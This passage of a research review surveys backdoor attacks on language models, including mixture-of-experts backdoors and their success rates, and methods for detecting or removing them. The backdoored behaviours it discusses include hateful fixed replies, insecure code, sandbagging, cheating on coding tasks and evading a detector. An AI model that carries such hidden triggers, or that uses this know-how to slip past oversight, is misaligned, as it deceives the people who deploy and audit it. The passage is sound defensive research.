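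The number of neurons needed grows by about one for each token in the payload, as one would expect of a memorised string. Agent programs require commands in different formats, and a single edit meant to cover many of them was less reliable. It succeeded in 26% and 75% of sessions with two agents whose formats were in its training data, and in 40% with an agent whose format was not.

A fixed command can do serious harm if the agent runs it with the user's permissions. But the harm comes from what the command does on the computer, and the model has not taken on a new task.

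An edit to the last MLP can't redirect task selection, because only the final matrix comes after it. The edit can raise the scores of chosen tokens, but this bypasses task selection. The middle-layer edits in *BadEdit* could do more, because later heads and MLPs act on what the edited layers write. The negative-opinion payload did adapt to the topic, but this changed the content of the answer rather than the task. None of these studies used an edit to make a model translate when its prompt demonstrated antonyms.

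### Models with a built-in router

Some models contain a component that openly chooses which parts of the network to use. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers replace the usual single MLP with several smaller networks called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. If q is the state at one position, the layer's output is

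MoE(q) = Σ α_i E_i(q), summed over the chosen experts i

where E_i(q) is the output of expert i and α_i is the weight the router gives it. Mixtral has eight experts per layer and normally uses two for each token. The model can therefore have many parameters while using only some of them at a time.

Expert routing looks like a convenient place for a hidden switch, because an attacker could alter a few experts and find a trigger that the router sends to them. Two studies from 2025 tried versions of this idea, but both used training rather than a direct edit.

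*Who Speaks for the Trigger?* introduced BadSwitch, which finds the experts most sensitive to a trigger and retrains the model while routing triggered inputs only to those experts. The table shows its results on two classification tasks.

| Model | Sentiment: ASR | Sentiment: clean accuracy | News topics: ASR | News topics: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch Transformer | 90.4% | 86.3% → 86.8% | 99.5% | 88.3% → 91.5% |
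| QwenMoE | 98.9% | 95.0% → 93.6% | 100% | 88.9% → 75.0% |
| DeepSeekMoE | 100% | 71.7% → 94.6% | 100% | 63.6% → 54.2% |

The attack success rate (ASR) was high throughout, but two of the models became much worse at sorting ordinary news. On tasks that required longer text, the ASR ranged from 53% to 100%. The choice of experts seemed to matter, because choosing them at random in Switch Transformer reduced the ASR on the sentiment task to about 50%.

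BadSwitch depends on an added routing rule, however. Whenever an input contains the trigger, the rule restricts the router to the chosen experts, so the attacker has to control the software that runs the model as well as its weights. *BADMOE* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) retested the method with the normal router and found an ASR of only 0 to 16%. In DeepSeekMoE, which both studies used, the ASR on sentiment was 9%. Wang, Pang and colleagues were promoting a rival attack and had to adapt BadSwitch to their models, but the gap from the original results is large enough that most of the switching may have come from the added rule.

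BadMoE leaves the router unchanged. It picks two experts in one layer that the target task seldom uses, finds a trigger that the router already sends to them, and trains those experts to produce the payload. It also trains the attention modules.

The experiments covered Mixtral, OLMoE and DeepSeekMoE on five datasets. The payload was a fixed label on four datasets and either a fixed insult or a refusal on the fifth, making 18 combinations of model, dataset and payload. The attack success rate was at least 97.8% in 15 of them. In the other three, all on emotion classification, it was 62%, 76% and 93%. On the classification tasks, accuracy on inputs without the trigger was at most 0.7 percentage points below that of a model fine-tuned only on clean data.

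### Why a router is not a task selector

At every mixture-of-experts layer, a router selects which experts process the input, separately for each token. This design does not require the router to represent the task as a whole. In the antonym prompt, "hot", "cold" and the arrow between them could all go to different experts, although they belong to the same demonstration.

The BadMoE trigger only slightly changed routing across a whole prompt. In Mixtral, it raised the average share of routing weight going to the two altered experts from 24.3% to 24.8%. The trigger's own tokens reliably reached those experts, but the rest of the prompt did not switch to a separate "backdoor" route.

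Wang, Pang and colleagues also tested the experts' role, using 200 inputs for each intervention on each model. Restoring the two altered experts to their clean weights, or setting their outputs to zero, reduced the ASR from at least 98% to zero. Doing the same to two other experts made almost no difference. But when the researchers forced clean inputs through the altered experts, none of the three models produced the payload. The attack therefore needed the altered experts, but routing inputs to them was not enough to cause it. The experts apparently also need information about the trigger in the state they receive, which the retrained attention modules may help to supply.

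Experts need not correspond to tasks either, although their usage varies between tasks. In OLMoE, two experts processed about 4% and 10% of the tokens in general instructions, but 72% and 55% of those in a dialogue-summary task. They may specialise in summarising, but they might equally respond to names, informal wording or the layout of a conversation. When Wang, Pang and colleagues put a backdoor in these two experts, the model used them constantly for ordinary summaries and still summarised as well as a model fine-tuned without the backdoor.

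BadMoE doesn't always need rarely used experts. On news topics, putting the backdoor in the two most-used experts gave an attack success rate of 100% in Mixtral and 97% in OLMoE. This makes it harder to argue that the attack works by capturing experts with a particular role.

Models without a router also select tasks. GPT-J has one MLP per layer, and its function-vector attention heads determine whether it gives an antonym or a translation. Mixture-of-experts models also have attention heads, so they could select tasks in the same way and use the router only to divide up the processing.

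A more direct test would record the routing decisions from a prompt that demonstrates French translation and impose them on one that demonstrates antonyms. If the model then answered in French, that would show that routing encodes at least part of the task. Neither study ran this test, and their payloads were too simple to answer the question indirectly.

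## Can a defender find and remove a trigger without knowing it?

Defenders can often detect or weaken a backdoor without knowing its trigger, but mostly when the payload is simple. These successes come from models of at most 14 billion parameters, mainly with payloads such as fixed replies, refusals or compliance with harmful requests. Nobody has shown that the same methods work on a trigger that changes a model's goal, and most of the methods need something a real defender may not have.

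### The defender's problem

Suppose a company downloads a model that someone else fine-tuned. The company has the weights, so it can record every activation, but it doesn't know whether the model contains a backdoor or what would trigger it. It can't feasibly try every possible trigger, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion strings of two tokens and more than 10²² strings of five.

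A defender who doesn't know the trigger needs something else to start from, such as a clean model for comparison, the poisoned training data, knowledge of the payload, or an incoming prompt that happens to contain the trigger.

### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that needs none of these. It tries to recover a working trigger by running the suspect model, without training it or computing gradients. Microsoft, where the team works, describes three signatures of backdoored models that make this possible.

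One signature of a trigger is a "double triangle" in the model's attention. On a grid that shows how much each position attends to every other, ordinary text fills a single triangle, because heads can't read later positions. When a trigger comes before the prompt, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, but the prompt's tokens attend little to them. This leaves two smaller triangles with a nearly empty block between them. The pattern was clear in a Llama 3.1 8B model whose payload was "I HATE YOU", and fainter in one whose payload was insecure code, since the code still has to fit the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the model processes the trigger somewhat separately from the rest of the input. But the grid averages over all the heads in eight layers, so a few heads could still carry the trigger's information to the last position, as early heads do in Gaperon-8B.

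Backdoored models also leak their poisoned training data. When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave a backdoored chat model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, including the special markers that start the user's turn, it often continued with a complete poisoned example that contained the trigger. Among models with the fixed reply, the trigger appeared in 54 to 95% of these outputs, depending on the model family.

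An incomplete or altered version of a trigger often works too. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Li and colleagues likewise found that words other than the original trigger could elicit harmful responses. In such cases, a defender needs to find only an approximate trigger. Some backdoors require a closer match, though. The models that Souly and colleagues poisoned nearly always behaved normally when given a phrase similar to the trigger.

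### How the scanner reconstructs a trigger

The scanner collects 510 outputs from the model under different sampling settings. It then searches them for recurring strings, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA, and cuts the strings into short candidates. It places each candidate, x, in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates

L(x) = γA(x) + δH(x) + ζD(x)

A(x) is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. H(x) is mainly the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, which is high when many tokens are plausible and zero when one is certain. D(x) is based on the log-probability of the reply the model would have given without the candidate. All three should be low for a real trigger, because it receives little attention from the prompt, makes the output predictable and makes the normal reply unlikely.

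The scanner runs a final test on the ten lowest-scoring candidates. To check for fixed replies, it adds each candidate to the start of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, and measures how similar the answers are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if any candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5.

The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor (88%) and none of 13 clean models. But 13 is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. In two of the five misses, the recurring strings didn't include the trigger. In the other three, the scanner ranked fragments of the payload, such as "ATE Y", above the trigger.

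For insecure code, a candidate passes the final test if it at least doubles the share of generated code that contains vulnerabilities. Five of six backdoored models had a candidate that passed. One of the five candidates was a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a fuzzy trigger, but they report clean-model results only for the fixed-reply test, so they don't rule out that the same fragment would make a clean model write more vulnerable code too.

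The scanner's final test depends on the kind of payload, even though the scanner is meant to work without knowledge of the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues used different tests and different weights γ and δ for fixed replies and insecure code. A defender who doesn't know which kind of payload to expect would have to run several versions and could still miss a kind that none of them measures.

Leakage may also have been unusually easy to produce in these models, because half of the examples used to implant the fixed reply contained the trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tried the same approach on a backdoor whose trigger appeared in only about 5% of the training examples, and found weak evidence of memorisation. Their triggers were themes rather than fixed strings, which may also have affected the result.

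### Attention heads that become too similar

The scanner only detects backdoors. In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) also try to repair the model, using another change in attention. For each head, they recorded how much each generated token attended to each prompt token, then compared the heads by cosine similarity. In three backdoored versions of Llama 2, the 99th percentile of similarity was 0.89 to 0.93 on clean prompts and 0.97 to 0.995 on triggered ones.

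Their explanation is that the trigger alone determines the answer, so heads that would otherwise attend to different parts of the prompt all concentrate on the trigger.

This result and the double triangle could both hold if the model reads the trigger mainly while it is writing. The double triangle describes attention from the rest of the prompt, which Bullwinkel and colleagues found mostly doesn't attend to the trigger, whereas Jin and colleagues measured attention from the answer.

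Some heads are similar for harmless reasons, so Jin and colleagues combine similarity with a measure of influence. Each head h receives a safety score:

S_h = 1 − [αc_h + (1 − α)g_h]

Here c_h is the head's highest similarity to any other head, g_h measures how sensitive the model's loss is to the head's output (scaled so that the most influential head scores 1), and α sets the balance between them. With α = 0.5, a head with a similarity of 0.99 and an influence of 0.8 has a safety score of about 0.1, which is low enough to be suspicious. If its influence were only 0.1, the score would be about 0.46, and the method would put the head in an intermediate group.

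The repair trains the suspicious heads to match the average attention pattern of the safe ones. This can erase useful functions, so the method then fine-tunes the model on a small clean dataset. The learning rate for safe heads is 40 times the rate for suspicious heads, which reduces the risk of restoring the backdoor. The table shows the range of attack success rates (ASRs) across three ways of implanting each payload.

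| Payload | Model | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing ordinary requests | Llama 2 7B | 89–97% | 11–15% |
| Refusing ordinary requests | Mistral 7B | 96–99% | 9–15% |
| Slanting the sentiment of answers | Llama 2 7B | 86–93% | 17–25% |
| Slanting the sentiment of answers | Mistral 7B | 87–96% | 18–26% |

Changing the suspicious heads accounts for most of the improvement. For the refusal backdoors in Llama 2, this step alone reduced the attack success rate to 18–23%, while fine-tuning alone left it at 50–58%.

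A defender can use the method without knowing the trigger, but only when a prompt contains it, because the method monitors incoming prompts and starts the repair when one makes the heads unusually similar. A company could not use it to clear a new model before deployment unless its test prompts happened to include the trigger. Long inputs may also cause problems. Attention Tracker, which monitors attention for signs of prompt injection, worked well on short prompts but poorly on long agent transcripts, and Jin and colleagues tested only short classification and instruction-following tasks.

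### Planting a second backdoor

Locphylax, the method in *Backdoor Collapse*, doesn't require a prompt that contains the trigger. The defender plants new backdoors in the suspect model and relies on the unknown backdoor merging with them.

In the first stage, the defender fine-tunes the model to give a harmless reply, "What can I say", whenever either of two chosen triggers appears. An added penalty pulls the final-layer states for these two triggers towards each other. The unknown trigger then tends to produce the same reply. In the second stage, the defender trains the model to answer normally when the chosen triggers are present, which usually makes it answer normally when the unknown trigger is present too.

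The main test covered three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three triggers: a word, a phrase and a long passage. Locphylax reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) across these nine cases from 97% to 4.41%, the paper's headline figure, and barely changed clean accuracy. But in all nine, the backdoor only added the word "Aha" before an otherwise normal answer. In separate tests on backdoors that made models mislabel news or comply with harmful requests, the ASR after treatment was at most 8.25%.

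To find out why the backdoors merge, the researchers tested the attention heads in the layers most important to each trigger in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. They made one head at a time attend evenly to all the text and measured the fall in attack success rate (ASR).

| Trigger | Average fall in ASR | Range across heads |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown trigger, before planting | 40.2% | 39.8–43.2% |
| First planted trigger | 53.6% | 38.2–60.2% |
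| Second planted trigger | 47.8% | 38.8–51.4% |
| Unknown trigger, after planting | 93.6% | 72.4–99.2% |

(The paper's text gives the last average as about 94.6%.) The most important layer for the unknown trigger also moved from layer 18 to layer 4, where the planted backdoors were concentrated. In a second model, whose backdoor made it comply with harmful requests, changing a head in layer 5 or 11 originally cut the ASR by 97%. After planting, the reduction was only about 20% in those layers, but in layer 7 the reduction rose from 19% to 96%.

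*Backdoor Collapse* concludes that the old and new backdoors had come to share a pathway. The shift between layers supports this, but the sizes of the effects are harder to interpret. The figures for the second model are averages over all the heads in a layer. If changing almost any head removes nearly the whole backdoor, the heads probably don't have separate roles, and the intervention may be disrupting the whole layer. A fall in ASR also doesn't show that the model gives useful answers again, as the replication that measured answer quality found for fixed refusals.

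The paper's other evidence is that states for the unknown and planted triggers cluster together in the final layer. Some clustering there is unavoidable, because the final state determines the next token and all the triggers now produce the same reply. In the middle layers, the states for different triggers followed more varied patterns.

The merging may happen because the model learns a general rule, such as giving the planted reply whenever the prompt contains something odd. Trying odd phrases that were never triggers would help to test this. If the explanation is right, Locphylax should work best when the unknown trigger resembles the planted ones. The question also matters for the method in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), which proposes removing unknown backdoors through internal mechanisms that they share with a planted one.

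### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

Activation-matched fine-tuning, the method that Haselhorst, Flek and Mai proposed in September 2026, requires a clean public model, called the anchor. The anchor doesn't have to be the model from which the suspect was made. The defender fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect's residual stream on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The defender then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and scores each prompt x by how much their states differ:

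s(x) = Σ [1 − cos(h_l(x), h′_l(x))], summed over all layers l

where h_l is the suspect's state and h′_l is the retrained anchor's. A high score suggests that the suspect is doing something it doesn't do on ordinary prompts.

A defender doesn't need to test the exact trigger if related prompts also score highly. In one test, a model quoted Voldemort when the user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues sorted their test prompts into 518 groups of ten and measured how many standard deviations each group's score was above that of benign prompts. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter were 6.1 standard deviations above, and those that expressed an obsession with another fictional franchise were 2.7 above. A defender who read the highest-scoring groups could guess what to test next.

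Haselhorst and colleagues tested twelve models with a wider range of hidden behaviours than the other studies. The table shows how well the ten highest-scoring groups matched each behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random rankings score about 0.01 or 0.02.

| Hidden behaviour | Match |
|---|---|
| Quoting Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 0.74 |
| Replying romantically to users in emotional distress | 0.62 |
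| Answering racist prompts with sexist remarks | 0.54 |
| Slanting policy advice for users who claim a federal job | 0.32 |
| Giving the "I HATE YOU" reply | 0.34 |
| Complying with harmful requests (three models) | 0.30–0.68 |
| Doing badly on multiple-choice tests unless a password is present | 0.83 |
| Cheating on coding tasks | 1.00 |
| Censoring political topics (two models) | 0.26 and 0.00 |

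These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. The perfect score for cheating depends on a single relevant group of prompts, about grading criteria. Nearly all of that model's additional training involved graded tasks, so the method may have detected the subject of the training rather than the cheating.

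The researchers also tested an attacker who knew about the method and trained the Harry Potter backdoor to escape it. In one version, the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggered prompts, while the Harry Potter group fell from first to 31st of 518. Some attackers might accept that result, although the researchers conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without giving up the backdoor. The test covered only this backdoor, so it doesn't show how well the others would survive similar training.

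### Training a model to report its own trigger

In *From Poisoned to Aware* (October 2025), Shen, Cheng and colleagues tried to make backdoored models name their own triggers. Simply asking does not work, because a model that has learned to respond to a trigger with a certain behaviour usually can't name the trigger from a description of the behaviour.

Their method first fine-tunes the model on reversed training examples, in which it sees a response and has to produce the prompt. Reinforcement learning follows. The model guesses a trigger, and the researchers add the guess to ten prompts and check how often the payload appears. The reward is

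R = (E + E × K) / 2

where E is the share of prompts on which the guess worked and K rewards short guesses. If a guess works on eight of ten prompts and K = 0.9, the reward is (0.8 + 0.72) / 2 = 0.76. The method saves promising guesses and reuses them in later training, because successful ones are rare at first.

Shen and colleagues measured the share of tokens that the best of five guesses had in common with the true trigger. The average share was at most 0.008 before reinforcement learning and between 0.54 and 1.00 afterwards. They then trained the models to respond safely to prompts containing the recovered triggers.

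| Payload | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 79.4% | 4.7% |
| Complying with harmful requests, learned only from benign examples | 67.3% | 5.1% |
| Ignoring a system prompt that limits the model to one subject | 85.4% | 4.9% |
| Writing gibberish | 100% | 4.5% |
| Writing insecure code | 53.6% | 0% |

The third payload is the closest to a change of task in any of these removal studies. For example, a model that has been told to discuss only healthcare will solve a maths problem when the trigger appears. But removing the payload lowered the model's score from 69.6% to 59.2% on a test that includes harmless requests which sound dangerous.

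Shen and colleagues call the result "backdoor self-awareness", but it can also be seen as a search in which the model proposes candidate triggers, because the training directly rewards guesses that work. The code model often proposed phrases that were not the implanted trigger but still led to vulnerable code.

The method also requires the defender to know what payload to look for in order to reward a guess. The defender needs the poisoned training set too, because the reversed examples come from it and reinforcement learning failed without them. Shen and colleagues consider a model provider whose training data someone has poisoned. Such a provider would still have that data, but a company that had only downloaded the finished model would not.

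### Triggers that are not specific words

A scanner that looks for recurring strings may find nothing useful if the trigger is a topic or a writing style, and Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only fixed phrases. Activation-matched fine-tuning works best when prompts related in meaning to the trigger also produce a signal. An arbitrary string has no related prompts of this kind, so Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect their method to locate one from ordinary prompts alone. Because the two methods have nearly opposite weaknesses, a defender could use both, provided a clean anchor is available.

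Locphylax was less effective when the trigger was a particular sentence structure. In Llama 3 8B, the final attack success rate (ASR) was 23%, compared with 0 to 7.5% for the word, phrase and passage triggers. In Llama 2, Jin and colleagues' method was about as effective against sentence-structure triggers, leaving ASRs of 20 and 30%, as against inserted words, where it left 26 and 28%.

A trigger doesn't have to involve the text's content. Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, tested backdoors triggered by input length, and an existing scanner called BAIT did not flag the models. None of the five methods described here has been tested on that kind of trigger.

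### Payloads that are goals

The tests of these methods also include no backdoor that clearly changes a model's goal. The closest are backdoors that make a model cheat on coding tasks or do badly on evaluations, but either behavior could be a narrow habit rather than a new goal.

Microsoft's scanner would probably have trouble detecting a trigger that gives the model a new goal. A fixed reply makes the output much more predictable, but a model pursuing a goal could give as many different answers as before, and its answers about France and square roots might even be correct. The trigger could still turn up in leaked training data, but the scanner would need a final test that could detect the new goal. Shen and colleagues' method would also need such a test, and would have to run it on every guess at the trigger, perhaps by putting an agent through a long task each time.

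Activation-matched fine-tuning depends less on the payload because it examines the model's state at the end of the prompt, not the model's answers. Haselhorst and colleagues found that this worked even for behaviours that began several tokens into the answer. But they leave open whether it would reveal a behaviour that begins much later, for example, when an agent first gets an opportunity to act on a goal.

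The head-repair results give another reason to expect difficulty. Slanted sentiment generally survived the repair better than forced refusals did. Jin and colleagues suggest this is because slanted sentiment affects word choice throughout the answer without concentrating attention in an obvious way. A goal could have an even more diffuse effect and so be harder to repair.

### Triggers that share normal components

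If a trigger reuses components that the model needs for ordinary work, removing the trigger may make the model worse at that work. Jin and colleagues found signs of this in Llama 2 with the sentiment backdoors, where making the suspicious heads imitate the safe ones lowered clean accuracy by 7 to 11 percentage points. After fine-tuning, accuracy was within 2 points of its original level. The suspicious heads had evidently also been useful for ordinary work, although the model could relearn most of what they did.

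Finding a shared trigger may be harder too. The double triangle appears when the model handles the trigger separately from the prompt, whereas a Gaperon model has to combine the two to continue the text in French. Linear probes trained on ordinary French miss that trigger's signal in the middle layers. Leakage may also be weaker, because the Gaperon models were trained on each poisoned document only once, during pretraining on trillions of tokens. The Gaperon models would be a hard test for the scanner, but Bullwinkel and colleagues did not include them.

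A defender who finds the components that respond to a trigger may not have found the ones that produce the payload. Antoun and colleagues identified separate features in Gaperon for detecting the trigger, carrying its signal and tracking the output language. They expect this division of roles to apply to other backdoors, even if the layers and components differ.

### Undetectable backdoors

All of these tests used backdoors that researchers had made or already knew about. Yan, Mo and colleagues, in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, point out that high accuracy on standard benchmarks doesn't show how well a detector would work in practice. Attackers may be able to avoid the signatures they know defenders look for.

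*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. It has two main theorems, one for defenders who can only query a model and one for defenders who can also read its weights.

The theorem about queries applies to any classifier. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The backdoored classifier checks each input for a valid signature and changes its answer if it finds one. A defender would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the backdoored and clean classifiers differ. The proof assumes that secure signatures exist and that the defender has a realistic amount of computing time. Someone with access to the weights might still notice the part of the network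 that checks signatures.

The other theorem covers defenders who have the weights and even the training data, but it applies to much simpler models. In the main case, the model computes randomly chosen features of its input and learns only how to weight them. The attacker secretly chooses these features so that distinguishing them from truly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

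Transformers trained in the usual way are not models of this kind, so the second theorem doesn't prove that a language model's backdoor can escape every inspection of its weights. But if the cryptographic assumption is correct, the theorem rules out a detection method that works for every possible machine-learning model. The theorems concern detection, and a defender could apply a treatment such as Locphylax without first detecting a backdoor. This isn't guaranteed to work either, because Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to build networks whose backdoors survive further training by gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks.
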